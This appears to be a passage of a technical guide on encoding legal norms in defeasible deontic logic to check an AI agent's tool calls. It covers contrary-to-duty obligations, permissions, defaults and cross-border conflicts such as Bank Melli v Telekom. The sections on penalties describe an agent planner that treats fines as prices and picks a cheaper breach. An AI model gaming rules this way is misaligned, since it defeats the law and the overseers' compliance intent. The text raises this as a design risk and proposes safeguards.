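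invoice ⇒O payIn7Days ⊗ pay5%Interest ⊗ pay10%Interest

A customer who misses the first two steps and pays with 10% interest has complied with this rule, though to a lesser degree. If three separate rules expressed the same duties, the customer would have broken two of them and would be judged non-compliant. Governatori and colleagues consider that judgment legally wrong, because the contract provides for late payment.

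The operator resembles "or", but the order matters. In classical logic, "a, or if not a then b" is equivalent to "a or b", which no longer shows that a comes first. Governatori and Rotolo keep the order and grade each outcome. A situation is ideal for a norm if nobody has broken it, sub-ideal if someone has broken the first duty but fulfilled a later one in the chain, and non-ideal if someone has broken every duty in the chain.

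Governatori and Rotolo describe contrary-to-duty obligations as a special kind of exception. Their disagreement with Prakken and Sergot is mostly about the word "exception", because in Governatori and Rotolo's system the first duty stays in force after the breach and the second does not override it.

A rule for combining norms in the 2006 system causes more trouble. Slightly simplified, it takes a norm that requires A and a norm that requires C if A fails, and merges them into A ⊗ C. This is harmless for an invoice. But suppose a company must keep customer data confidential and must inform the regulator if data leaks. The merged norm is "keep it confidential ⊗ inform the regulator", so a company that leaks data and reports the leak counts as having made good the breach, even though reporting the leak does not make it lawful.

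Governatori later accepted in a footnote that some norms have this form although the second duty does not legally compensate for a breach of the first. Libal and colleagues make this distinction central to their framework, in which a repair need not be a compensation. A programmer should therefore write ⊗ only where a lawyer has decided that the second duty repairs the breach. For other duties that follow a breach, a separate rule such as e₃ above is enough, since it derives the new duty and leaves the breach unrepaired.

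### The Privacy Act in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) adds obligations, permissions and the operator ⊗ to the defeasible theories described earlier. Encoding the fictional Privacy Act in DDL takes four rules. As before, A stands for collecting personal data, B for destroying it unread, C for the court order and D for collecting medical data.

- r₁: ⇒O ¬A ⊗ B
- r₂: C ⇒P A
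- r₃: ⇒O ¬D
- r₄: P A ⇒P D

The priorities are r₂ > r₁ and r₄ > r₃. In *Business Process Compliance*, Governatori (2017) encodes the Act in almost the same way, but swaps the roles of personal and medical data. After each step, a program compares the facts with the norms in force. In the test case, an entity without a court order collects both kinds of data and then destroys the personal data unread.

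1. There is no court order, so r₂ does not apply. Nothing opposes r₁, and O¬A is in force.
2. Only r₂ could have yielded P A, so that permission does not hold. r₄ therefore does not apply either, and r₃ puts O¬D in force.
3. The entity collects both kinds of data. A breaks O¬A and D breaks O¬D.
4. Because of the first breach, r₁ moves to the next duty in its chain, and O B comes into force. r₃ has no further duty to offer.
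5. The entity destroys the personal data. This fulfils O B and compensates for the breach of O¬A.
6. The breach of O¬D remains uncompensated, so the verdict is "not compliant".

This is the answer the legal professionals gave. Governatori suspects that many other logics get the case wrong. If a logic permits anything that occurs in at least one acceptable state, and a state with a repaired breach is acceptable, then the logic permits the illegal collection. It would then permit the collection of medical data too.

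If there is a court order (C), r₂ defeats r₁ and r₄ defeats r₃, so the duty to destroy what the agent collected (O B) never comes into force. If the order later turns out to have been void from the start, the operator removes C from the facts and runs the rules again. The collection in the log then breaches the ban on collecting (O¬A), and O B comes into force.

The way a programmer encodes the defence in section 2 of the Act decides the verdict:

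| Encoding of the defence | Only personal data collected, then destroyed | Medical data collected as well |
|---|---|---|
| as an exception: B ⇒P A, ranked above r₁ | compliant, no breach on record | compliant, no breach on record |
| as a separate duty: O¬A, A ⇒O B | not compliant | not compliant |
| with ⊗, as in r₁ | weakly compliant | not compliant |

Only the encoding with ⊗ matches the Act in both columns. The encoding with an exception is the worst of the three, because it clears the medical data as well, as the same mistake did in Catala, and before the destruction it shows a breach but gives the agent no duty to destroy anything.

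Rules r₁ to r₄ do not stop the agent from forfeiting the defence by opening the file. DDL allows derived obligations as premises, so the company can add an in-house rule, O B ⇒O ¬open, which blocks calls to open the file for as long as the duty to destroy the data is in force. The company should label this rule as its own, or an audit will report an opened file as a further breach of the Act.

### Penalties as prices

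If paying a penalty counts as compliance, an agent can treat the penalty as a price. Suppose paying a $10,000 invoice late saves a company $800 and costs 5% interest, or $500. An agent instructed to keep costs down while complying will pay late. This may be acceptable for an invoice, since the supplier agreed to the interest and receives it.

It is much less acceptable for a statutory offence. Governatori and colleagues also use ⊗ for section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids credit activities without a licence:

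- ⇒O ¬creditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits
- creditLicence ⇒P creditActivity

The licence rule outranks the ban. Under this encoding, an unlicensed lender who pays the civil penalty has complied with the norm, though to a lesser degree. An agent that expects to earn more than 2,000 penalty units from unlicensed lending would therefore have a reason to go ahead. The rule also omits the section's criminal penalty, which can include two years in prison. The civil penalty punishes the lender and gives the borrowers nothing, so the encoding that makes payment a separate duty fits better. Under that encoding, the lender owes the penalty and is still in breach after paying it.

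Some legal theorists would defend the reading with ⊗. Governatori and Rotolo cite Hans Kelsen, who understood legal norms as provisions for sanctions, and observe that the person subject to such a norm can read it as "do this or face a sanction". Robaldo and Liga go further and assume that a duty without a penalty has no legal effect. Where the law leaves the penalty open, they suggest writing p ⊗ tbd(p), where "tbd" stands for a penalty a judge will decide later. They acknowledge that ⊗ also expresses compensation but leave that out for simplicity. A gate has to account for compensation, because an engine that follows the definition of ⊗ will mark the breach as compensated once the company has paid the fine.

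The risk is greatest when the agent uses the rules to plan. Governatori and Rotolo define a function that returns the acceptable courses of action in a given situation. For the norm A ⊗ B, before anyone has acted, it returns both "do A" and "break A and do B". They note that one still has to pick out the ideal course, and they leave a measure for degrees of violation to future work. A planner that accepts any course on the list and prefers the one that uses the fewest resources will choose the breach whenever B uses fewer than A.

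The simplest protection is for the gate to check a proposed call against only the first duty in each chain, whatever the agent promises to do afterwards, and to apply the later duties only to past breaches. A planner should follow the same rule and treat the second duty, B, as a remedy only for a breach it did not choose.

In Governatori's tutorial, a process is "compliant" if it has compensated for every violation, and "fully compliant" only if there were none. A manager who sees "compliant" on a dashboard will probably assume there were no violations. It is safer to store the breach and its repair as separate entries in the log, so that a month with a hundred repaired breaches looks different from a month without any. Libal and colleagues similarly use explicit markers for sanctions, which can stay in place even after a repair.

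Some penalties are collected automatically. For example, a data provider might deduct a fixed fee from a company's deposit whenever its agent exceeds the permitted number of requests. The duty to pay is then always fulfilled, so the norm has the form a ⊗ ⊤, where a is the duty to stay within the limit. In a later article in Robaldo and van der Torre's collection, Governatori and Rotolo reject simplifying such an expression to ⊤, because they want to keep track of violations. Although nobody can fail to meet ⊤, the simplification would remove the limit on requests from the rules. With a ⊗ ⊤, the log still shows that the agent exceeded its limit, even when the deposit covers the fee.

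## Permissions and what silence in the rules means

An agent can breach only a norm that requires or forbids something. Many of the calls that reach a gate fall under no such norm, but the gate still has to return a verdict. Either a rule expressly allows the call or no rule covers it. Statutes often distinguish these two cases, but standard deontic logic (SDL) treats them alike because it defines P *a* (*a* is permitted) as ¬O¬*a* (there is no obligation not to do *a*).

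### Two meanings of "permitted"

A norm that allows an act gives a strong permission. Weak permission is the mere absence of a prohibition. In defeasible deontic logic (DDL), Governatori and colleagues define both exactly, with separate grades of proof for obligations (∂O) and permissions (∂P):

- *a* is strongly permitted if +∂P *a*. Unless the permission is itself a given fact, some permission rule for *a* must apply, and every applicable obligation rule for ¬*a* must lose to a stronger applicable rule for *a*.
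- *a* is weakly permitted if −∂O ¬*a*. The logic shows that it cannot derive a duty to refrain from *a*.

A strong permission implies a weak one, since this logic never derives both a permission and the opposite duty. The reverse does not hold. If no norm mentions renaming files, an agent has only a weak permission to rename one.

Section 3 of the fictional Privacy Act forbids collecting medical data unless the entity is permitted to collect personal data. In the rule P A ⇒P D, "permitted" means strongly permitted, because in DDL the premise P A holds only if the logic derives it from a permissive norm. Weak permission, which requires only that an action is not forbidden, would give the same verdicts under the Act as written, because the ban on collecting personal data is in force whenever there is no court order.

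The two readings give different results once the ban has a gap. Suppose an amendment limits section 1 to organisations with more than ten employees. A clinic with five employees may then collect personal data, although nobody has authorised it to. If weak permission satisfied section 3, an amendment meant to spare small firms some paperwork would also let the clinic collect medical data, which is more sensitive. If section 3 requires strong permission, the ban on medical data still applies to the clinic. A programmer who wants the weak reading can write ¬O¬A as the premise instead of P A.

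Other rules depend on weak permission. Governatori and Mullins give an example about income tax in Italy. Anyone who lives there for more than 183 consecutive days in a year must pay Italian tax on their worldwide income. Citizens of countries with a tax treaty are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence at home. Anyone who is exempt for a different reason and does not pay in Italy must declare where they do pay. With *t* for paying the tax in Italy, the last norm becomes

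¬O *t*, ¬P ¬*t*, ¬*t* ⇒O declare

A visitor who stays for 100 days must file the declaration because the visitor has no duty to pay and no norm grants an exemption. For the treaty citizen, the logic derives P ¬*t*, so the second premise fails and no declaration is due. A checker with only one kind of permission cannot distinguish between the two cases.

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin held that permission has only one prescriptive sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. Even if they are right, a checker has to record whether a permission is weak or strong, because the tax rule depends on how the exemption arose.

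### Permissions that lift bans and duties

Explicit permissions in law are often exceptions to a ban. Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health*, encoded Article 6 of the GDPR this way for a hospital in Turin that treats some patients at home. One rule forbids processing personal data at any time. Separate permission rules, each ranked above the ban, lift it if the patient has consented, if a contract requires the processing, or if someone's vital interests are at stake. When a patient consents, Article 7 also requires the hospital to be able to prove it.

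An exception that permits what another rule bans needs a permission rule. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign permits them. If the programmer writes the exception as an obligation rule, sign ⇒O Uturn, and ranks it above the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to make a U-turn. Without the ranking, the two rules block each other and the U-turn is only weakly permitted.

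Sometimes the law removes a ban without granting anything. Suppose a court suspends an export ban while it hears a challenge to it. A defeater, suspended ⇝ export, can represent this. The logic can no longer derive the ban, so exporting is weakly permitted, but any rule with the premise P export stays inactive. Governatori and colleagues also give a definition under which defeaters produce strong permissions, so a programmer should check which definition an engine uses.

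A dispensation releases an agent from a duty. Joshi and colleagues make it one of the four basic notions of their policy language, next to permission, prohibition and obligation. In DDL, a dispensation from *a* is simply a permission not to do *a*, as in this example from Governatori and colleagues:

- order ⇒O pay
- order, creditor ⇒P ¬pay

If the second rule outranks the first, a customer to whom the vendor owes the same amount does not have to pay. The customer may still pay, because permission to pay (P pay) and permission not to pay (P ¬pay) do not conflict. If a programmer wrote this release from the duty to pay as a ban on paying, the gate would block a lawful payment.

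A dispensation matters mostly for audits and reminders. Because of the second rule, the unpaid order is not a breach, and the program does not report it as one. By contrast, a customer who pays late with interest under a ⊗ rule has committed a breach and repaired it.

### Free choice between two suppliers

Suppose that, under company policy, a purchasing agent may buy from supplier X or supplier Y. Most people would understand that either supplier is fine. Let *x* and *y* stand for the two purchases. In SDL, P(*x* ∨ *y*) means only that at least one ideal world contains a purchase from X or from Y. This is true even if every purchase from X is illegal, so the gate cannot approve an order from X on the strength of it. An obvious remedy is to add the principle of free choice:

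P(*p* ∨ *q*) → (P *p* ∧ P *q*)

But now let *z* be any other act, such as emptying the company's bank account.

1. ⊢ *x* → (*x* ∨ *z*) (propositional logic)
2. P *x* → P(*x* ∨ *z*) (from 1, because in SDL whatever follows from a permitted act is also permitted)
3. P(*x* ∨ *z*) → (P *x* ∧ P *z*) (free choice)
4. P *x* → P *z* (from 2 and 3)

Permission to buy from X therefore implies permission to do anything. A duty to buy from X now leads to a contradiction, because in SDL the duty implies permission to buy from X, which in turn implies permission not to. SDL always contains some duties, since it makes every logical truth obligatory, so adding free choice makes the whole system inconsistent.

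Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, trace the problem to line 2, which is the counterpart for permissions of the closure behind Ross's paradox. One of their logics drops it, makes strong permission (Ps) a separate operator from weak permission (Pw), and replaces free choice with two guarded axioms:

- Ps(*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ O¬*p* → Ps *q*
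- Ps(*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ Pw *p* ∧ Pw *q* → Ps *p* ∧ Ps *q*

If no norm forbids dealing with either supplier, the second axiom permits both. If a sanctions law then forbids dealing with X, the first axiom permits only Y. Neither axiom permits *z*, because the policy doesn't mention it and the logic no longer allows adding it to the "or".

Governatori and Rotolo use an online shop's returns policy to show why the separate permissions matter. A customer whose clothes don't fit may exchange them, or keep them and get a partial refund, but not both. Customers who exercise the right to an exchange must use the original packaging. Suppose a shopping agent chooses the exchange. That rules out the refund, so the first axiom yields a strong permission to exchange, and the packaging duty follows. Without some free choice principle, the logic would derive neither the permission nor the duty, and the agent might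 return the clothes without the original packaging.

The guarded axioms still depend on careful drafting. A policy might state that the agent "may or may not" contact the customer. If a drafter writes this as Ps(*c* ∨ ¬*c*), the formula permits a logical truth, which is equivalent to "*c* or not *c* or *q*" for any *q*. The second axiom then turns every weak permission into a strong one. Governatori and Rotolo suggest an extra axiom that rules out permissions for logical truths.

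A permission to "buy from X" can also permit too much, because the phrase is equivalent to "buy from X and pay, or buy from X and don't pay". The second axiom then permits the agent to buy without paying unless the rules expressly forbid that combination. A general duty to pay is not enough because, without closure, the logic cannot derive the narrower ban from it.

DDL avoids these problems because its rules have no "or" in their conclusions. The programmer writes two separate permissions, ⇒P *x* and ⇒P *y*. If the policy allows only one supplier per order, two stronger rules, *x* ⇒O ¬*y* and *y* ⇒O ¬*x*, forbid the second purchase after the first.

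Governatori and colleagues also have an operator, ⊙, that lists permissions in order of preference, but it does not express a free choice. From ⇒P *x* ⊙ *y*, the logic derives P *y* only if it has refuted P *x*, for example because a ban on *x* is in force. They apply the operator to the US Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages instead of actual damages. Under their proof conditions, however, an owner with a right to actual damages gets no permission to claim statutory ones.

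### When no rule applies

If neither a permission nor a prohibition covers a call, the gate needs a default. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) formalise two in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. Under prohibitive closure, or default-deny, an act is forbidden unless the program can prove that it is permitted. Under permissive closure, or default-permit, an act is permitted unless the program can prove that it is forbidden. They recommend default-deny for sensitive acts, such as sharing a user's information, and default-permit for simple ones, such as walking.

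Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, uses default-deny. Users tell it in plain English what it may pass on, and can add exceptions or change their minds. It answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues. The dialogues covered only one kind of act, sharing what someone likes or dislikes, and one person's wishes at a time, so choosing a default was much easier than it is for a body of law.

Security engines usually deny any action that no rule expressly permits. Liberal legal systems apply that principle to public authorities, which need a legal basis for what they do, but private persons may do anything the law does not forbid. Suppose an agent proposes to publish a ranking of local restaurants by the number of hygiene complaints against them, and no rule forbids or authorises this. The checker should allow it if a private person runs the agent and block it if a public authority does.

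| Who runs the agent | Default-permit | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| a consumer magazine | publishes lawfully | refuses a lawful publication |
| a city government | publishes without a legal basis | refuses correctly |

The city's mistake is hard to undo. Customers will have read the ranking before anyone withdraws it, and the restaurants may sue. An editor can correct the magazine's mistake by approving the article the next day. But an agent that is often refused in this way is of little use, and its operator may be tempted to switch the gate off or add a rule that permits everything.

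Wrongly refusing an action can also break the law. After an illegal collection of personal data, the Privacy Act's rule ⇒O ¬A ⊗ B requires destroying the data. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, a duty implies a weak permission but not a strong one, so a gate that demands a strong permission for every call would block the deletion the Act requires. The gate can avoid this by letting a call through if the logic derives either a permission or a duty to make it. Olson and colleagues do this by treating every obligation as a permission when they check a plan.

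The liberal principle concerns the law as a whole, but a gate checks actions only against the rules that someone has encoded. If the magazine's rule file contains nothing about publishing complaints, the law may contain nothing about it either, or the programmer may have left out the law of defamation. Default-permit is defensible only in a field where a lawyer has confirmed that the file contains all the relevant prohibitions. New tools are a particular risk because no rule will mention them until somebody writes one.

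Some areas of law also prohibit private companies from doing anything the rules don't expressly permit. For example, under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company may not process personal data without one of the listed grounds. Amantea and colleagues wrote that ban as a separate norm, which is better than relying on the engine's default because an auditor can then cite Article 6 for a breach. A refusal by default shows only that the gate found no permission.

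When the gate lets a call through by default, it should likewise never store that call as P *a*. Otherwise the clinic in the amended Privacy Act would get a strong permission to collect personal data merely because the gate had once found no ban, and section 3 would then let it collect medical data.

Even the absence of a ban can be disputed in court. In *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure*, Governatori and Rotolo point out that a judge must determine weak permissions in criminal trials because no explicit prohibition exists. They sketch a dialogue game for making that determination.

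### Whether conflicting duties permit both acts

Weak permissions can also arise when rules conflict and the law doesn't rank them. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one norm forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency, with no ranking between the two. During an emergency the rules block each other, so the logic derives neither duty, and both entering and staying out are weakly permitted.

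Governatori and Mullins defend this result against two alternatives. The first is that neither act is permitted, so the driver breaks the law either way. They reject this because legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts, which makes it reasonable to assume that the law is consistent. The second is to leave the matter open. They reject this because another norm may depend on whether entering was permitted, and a judge who has to apply that norm cannot decline to decide.

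Their argument suits a judge reviewing a past action better than a gate deciding whether to allow one. Suppose one norm requires an agent to delete a record and another requires it to keep the record. If a weak permission is enough, the gate allows the deletion, which is irreversible. If the gate requires a strong permission or a duty, it finds neither and blocks the deletion. In practice, this favours the duty to keep the record, which is the better outcome until a person resolves the conflict, because someone can still delete the record later.

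*Credulous* reasoning accepts a duty if it belongs to at least one acceptable set of conclusions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* takes this approach on the ground that more sceptical reasoning would discard viable duties too early. It would not help the gate here, because the duty to delete belongs to one such set and the duty to keep to another, so the gate could justify either act.

It is also unclear whether a permission that results from a conflict should count when the program applies other norms. Governatori and Rotolo argue in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* that the law sometimes requires an unresolved conflict to affect how other norms apply, and sometimes prevents it from doing so. Suppose a banking statute required banks to collect personal data, and no rule settled whether that statute or the Privacy Act prevailed. A bank would then have a weak permission to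 collect personal data. Because section 3 requires a strong permission, the bank still could not collect medical data.

*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) shows that several standard ways of computing conclusions in logic programming and formal argumentation fail to capture weak permission when duties conflict. Under well-founded and grounded semantics, the two duties in the park example remain undecided, so neither can be shown to fail. Stable semantics gives two solutions with one duty in each, and neither weak permission holds in both. A programmer can test a reasoning engine on the two park rules before relying on its answers about what is permitted.

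## Conflicting obligations within and between legal systems

Sometimes one valid rule requires an agent to keep a record that another requires it to delete. Priorities between norms settle many of these conflicts, but not all. Companies that operate in several countries are especially likely to face unresolved conflicts, because no country's law outranks another's. A runtime check still has to return a usable verdict in these cases, and standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot provide one.

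### Why standard deontic logic breaks down

Let *k* stand for keeping the record. Two norms and axiom D are enough for a contradiction:

1. O *k* (the retention rule)
2. O¬*k* (the deletion rule)
3. O *k* → ¬O¬*k* (D)
4. ¬O¬*k* (from 1 and 3)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so in classical logic every statement follows. In Chisholm's paradox, the contradiction appeared only after the agent had broken a duty. Here the checker fails as soon as someone enters the second norm, even though nobody has broken a duty.

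Giving up D removes the contradiction, but the checker remains useless. Let *q* be any other act, such as emptying the company's bank account:

1. ⊢ *k* → (¬*k* → *q*) (propositional logic)
2. O(¬*k* → *q*) (from 1 and the retention rule, by closure)
3. O¬*k* → O *q* (from 2, by K)
4. O *q* (from 3 and the deletion rule)

No world satisfies both the duty to keep the record and the duty to delete it, so there are no ideal worlds. Any statement is then trivially true in all ideal worlds, which makes every act obligatory. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. A logic that can handle conflicts has to stop the two duties from combining in this way.

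### Four answers to an unresolved conflict

Suppose a third norm requires the agent to log every deletion request, and neither the retention rule nor the deletion rule takes priority over the other. The agent now proposes to delete the record.

| Answer | Conclusion | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Draw neither conclusion (defeasible logic) | a duty to log, but no duty to keep or delete | logs the request; deletes the record if the gate permits by default, and keeps it if the gate denies by default |
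| Offer each consistent set of duties (van Fraassen, Horty) | either "keep and log" or "delete and log" | picks one set and follows it |
| Halt with an error (Catala) | none | waits for a person |
| Choose the least serious breach | the weightier duty prevails | fulfils that duty and records the breach of the other |

Defeasible logic's conclusion that neither duty holds is easy to misread, because the output looks the same as for a record that no norm mentions. If a gate treats this output as permission, the agent can destroy a record that a court may later say it had to keep.

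An engine can distinguish conflicting duties from a missing norm if it also reports which duties have support, as ambiguity-propagating logics do. If both duties have support but the engine can prove neither, the gate should return "conflict". If neither has support, no encoded norm covers the record, and the gate can apply its usual default.

Governatori and Mullins assume that the legal system is consistent when they treat both acts as permitted. That assumption is reasonable for a single country's law but not for the laws of two countries taken together.

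Bas van Fraassen proposed in the 1970s that when duties conflict, one should reason from the largest sets of duties that a person can fulfil together. John Horty later showed that Reiter's default logic can express this idea, with one extension for each set. A duty that belongs to every set, like the duty to log, holds whichever set the agent picks. The gate should store the agent's first choice and apply it to later calls that raise the same conflict. Otherwise, if the conflict affects a hundred records of one customer, the agent might delete sixty and keep forty, and the company would be in breach whichever rule a court preferred.

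Halting protects the record, but a Catala program stops altogether, so the agent gets no verdict on logging either. If the record is still there when the deadline for deletion passes, the company has broken the deletion rule.

The person who resolves the conflict shouldn't have to resolve it again for the next record. Heydari and Leowald describe Horty's theory of precedent, which suggests how to reuse such decisions. Suppose a bylaw bars vehicles from a park, and a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. The court ranked danger above recreation, so a motor scooter that poses the same danger is a vehicle too. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the precedent doesn't settle whether it is a vehicle.

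A gate could store a compliance officer's decisions in the same way. If the officer decides that a court's preservation order outweighs a customer's deletion request, the gate can apply that ranking whenever the same two reasons conflict. If a third reason also applies, the gate refers the case to the officer.

Choosing the least serious breach requires a weight w(n) for each norm n. The cost of a course of action *a* is then

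cost(*a*) = Σ w(n), summed over the norms that *a* breaks,

and the agent takes the cheapest course, counting inaction as one of the options. If destroying evidence weighs 10 and deleting a record late weighs 2, the agent keeps the record. Someone has to supply the weights, and statutes rarely do. The planner must also keep them apart from its ordinary costs, or it will treat them as prices.

### Conflicts that affect only some calls

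A conflict between two norms does not necessarily affect every call they cover. In their calculus for norm conflicts, Olson and colleagues distinguish three types by how far the acts overlap:

- In a direct conflict, both norms concern the same act. One requires the agent to send a report and the other forbids it.
- In an indirect conflict, one act is a special case of the other. One norm forbids sending customer data abroad and the other requires sending customers' addresses to a foreign courier.
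- In an intersecting conflict, the acts share only some cases. One norm requires the agent to email all quarterly reports and the other forbids emailing medical data, so they clash only over quarterly reports that contain medical data.

Norms can also overlap only in some contexts, such as on certain days. The gate needs to hold back only the calls that fall in the overlap, so the agent can keep emailing the other reports.

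Olson and colleagues prove that in their calculus, when two norms directly conflict, the later one completely defeats the earlier one wherever their contexts overlap. The calculus separates what someone has said from what follows from it. If a person says "you cannot help cook", it follows by default that you cannot help cook vegetables. A later statement to the contrary blocks such inferences where the two overlap. If someone says "you must help cook on Monday" and later "you cannot help cook in the morning", the duty lapses for Monday morning but continues for the afternoon.

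Ranking rules by date, so that the later one prevails, suits an agent that takes instructions from one person or one compliance office, whose latest statement replaces earlier ones. It doesn't work between legislatures, because neither can repeal the other's law. A US sanctions act of 2012 would defeat a 1996 EU regulation that forbids companies to comply with it, and the EU's 2018 update to the regulation would then reverse the ranking.

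### Two contracts and one ship

Some conflicts leave both duties in force. Governatori and Mullins discuss the English case *J Lauritzen v Wijsmuller* (1990). A company planned to use two ships, Super Servant 1 and Super Servant 2, for two contracts. Super Servant 2 sank, and the remaining ship could not do both jobs. The company decided that it could not fulfil one of the contracts, but the court held that it was in breach and ordered it to pay damages.

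If the logic had cancelled both duties because they conflicted, the disappointed client would have had no claim. Governatori and Mullins therefore derive both duties, each with its compensation:

- ⇒O contract1 ⊗ damages1
- ⇒O contract2 ⊗ damages2

Whichever contract the company breaks, it owes damages under that contract.

A strict gate handles this case badly. Suppose an agent books the ships and proposes to assign the remaining one to the first contract. The gate blocks that call because it makes a breach of the second contract certain, and it blocks the opposite assignment for the same reason. The ship then stays in port and the company owes damages to both clients. Before blocking a call because it leads to a breach, the gate has to compare the result with what will happen if the agent does nothing. Choosing the least serious breach makes sense here, since both contracts provide for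 compensation in money and the company can estimate the two amounts.

The engine can detect such a conflict only if its rules state that the acts exclude each other. In another example from Governatori and Mullins, one norm forbids campers in a forest to light a fire, and another requires park rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. Without a rule that lighting a gas burner counts as lighting a fire, an engine derives both duties and reports no conflict. The defeasible closure rule from the camping example extends the ban on fires to gas burners, so that priorities can resolve the conflict. For a software agent, the programmer has to declare that tools such as `archive_record` and `erase_record` exclude each other when applied to the same record.

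### Bank Melli and the Blocking Regulation

The conflicts discussed so far arise within one legal system, where a court can in principle settle them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a harder conflict, between two legal systems, in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), a dispute between an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany and the telephone company that served it.

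In November 2018, after leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States reimposed secondary sanctions, which forbid companies outside the US to trade with anyone on a US sanctions list. The list included Bank Melli. Telekom belongs to a group that earned about half its turnover in the US. Eleven days after the sanctions took effect, Telekom terminated all its contracts with the bank and with at least four other listed companies with links to Iran. The bank had always paid on time, and its German branch couldn't do business without telephone and internet connections.

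The EU has a law against this effect of foreign sanctions, Regulation 2271/96, known as the Blocking Statute. According to *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*, the EU adopted it in response to US measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted companies outside the US. Article 5 forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in an annex, though the European Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU.

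Four rules express the core of the case. The EU and US labels on the operators show the legal system of each duty or permission.

- eu: euCompany, lawInAnnex ⇒O_EU ¬comply
- au: authorised ⇒P_EU comply
- us: onUSList ⇒O_US ¬serve
- df: ¬serve, becauseOfSanctions → comply

Here au > eu, and the definition df states that ending the service because of the sanctions counts as complying with them. Axiom D can hold within each system, so O_EU *p* and O_EU ¬*p* would still contradict each other, but O_EU *p* and O_US ¬*p* do not, and the logic can represent a company subject to both.

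| What the company does | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| keeps serving the bank | no breach | breach |
| ends the service because of the sanctions, without authorisation | breach | no breach |
| ends the service because of the sanctions, with authorisation | no breach | no breach |
| ends the service for an unrelated business reason | no breach | no breach |

The authorisation is an exception that defeats the EU ban, just as a court order defeats the Privacy Act's ban on collecting personal data. The company can then satisfy both systems. A company that has no authorisation and no other reason to leave faces a true conflict, because it breaks one of the two laws whatever it does.

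A programmer might want to add another exception for companies that would lose heavily in the US. The judgment rules this out, because authorisation is the only derogation from the ban. The loss matters at a later stage, when a court decides what follows from the breach:

- breach_EU, ¬disproportionate ⇒ terminationVoid

Under German law, a termination that breaks a statutory ban is void. The CJEU held that a court may apply this rule unless the effects on the company are disproportionate. The court has to weigh the aims of the Regulation against the likelihood and size of the company's losses. It may also consider that Telekom never applied for an authorisation. If the losses would be disproportionate, the termination stands, but the company has still broken the ban and could face a fine of up to €500,000 in Germany.

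### What the case means for a gate

Article 5 depends on the company's reason for acting, which the call `terminate_contract` does not contain. The CJEU held that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if all the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it was not. An explanation written by the model would be poor proof, and a business decision dated before the sanctions would be much better.

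Refusing an action can be unlawful, although it is the cautious verdict in most of the examples so far. Suppose an EU company adds the US sanctions to its rule file like any other norm, and the gate then blocks a service for Bank Melli and logs "prohibited: US sanctions". Article 5 of the Regulation forbids complying with those sanctions "actively or by deliberate omission", so the log entry documents the forbidden conduct and may be evidence against the company.

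The four answers to a conflict also work out differently in this case. Suppose a programmer ignores the company's reasons and the labels on the operators, and writes one rule that requires the service and one that forbids it. In defeasible logic these rules block each other, so the agent may disconnect the bank and an audit finds no breach. Van Fraassen's approach treats "serve" and "disconnect" as equally acceptable, although a German court would accept only one of them as lawful. A halt leaves the bank connected until someone decides, which keeps the company within EU law but increases its legal risk in the US.

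Choosing the least serious breach is the least suitable method here if seriousness is measured in money. A German fine of at most €500,000 is far smaller than the loss of half a group's turnover, so the agent would always obey the US sanctions. The CJEU pointed out that the listed laws can take effect through the mere threat of legal consequences. The Regulation exists to counteract that effect, but an agent that compares penalties would let the threat work in full.

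A gate should therefore hand such a call to a person. The company should also prepare, and can ask the Commission for an authorisation before any agent handles the customer's account. The German court that referred the case expected the Commission to grant authorisations sparingly, and doubted that the risk of economic loss alone would be enough to get one.

The facts behind the rules also change. In 2025 the EU reinstated its own sanctions on Iran, and Freshfields' *Snap back of Iran sanctions* lists Bank Melli among the banks whose assets the EU has frozen. According to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3*, the measures also forbid making funds or economic resources available to listed parties. Someone would have to decide whether a telephone line is an economic resource, but a gate that still treated Bank Melli as a protected customer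 because of the 2021 judgment would rely on outdated law.

The opposite change may be coming for the International Criminal Court. The US added the Court itself to its sanctions list on 9 October 2026, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to activate the Blocking Statute. On 4 December, the EU's justice commissioner gave journalists no clear answer on this, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. As long as the annex does not list the US measure, lawInAnnex is false and rule eu does not apply. If the Commission adds it, an EU software company that cuts off the Court because of the sanctions will breach Article 5 with a call that was compatible with it the day before. The gate should therefore read the annex as data that can change, not have its contents built into the rules.

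### Which law applies, and in what role

A checker that deals with several legal systems has to keep three questions apart:

- Which law applies?
- What does that law require?
- Does a duty under a foreign law count as a norm, or only as a fact?

Lawyers answer the first question with private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts may hear a case and whose law those courts apply. In a modular model of these rules, each legal system consists of separate modules that can query one another. A court's main module calls four others in order:

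1. The jurisdiction module determines whether the country's courts may hear the case.
2. The competence module determines which of those courts should hear it.
3. The applicable-law module selects a legal system, which may be foreign.
4. The substantive-law module of the selected system decides the outcome.

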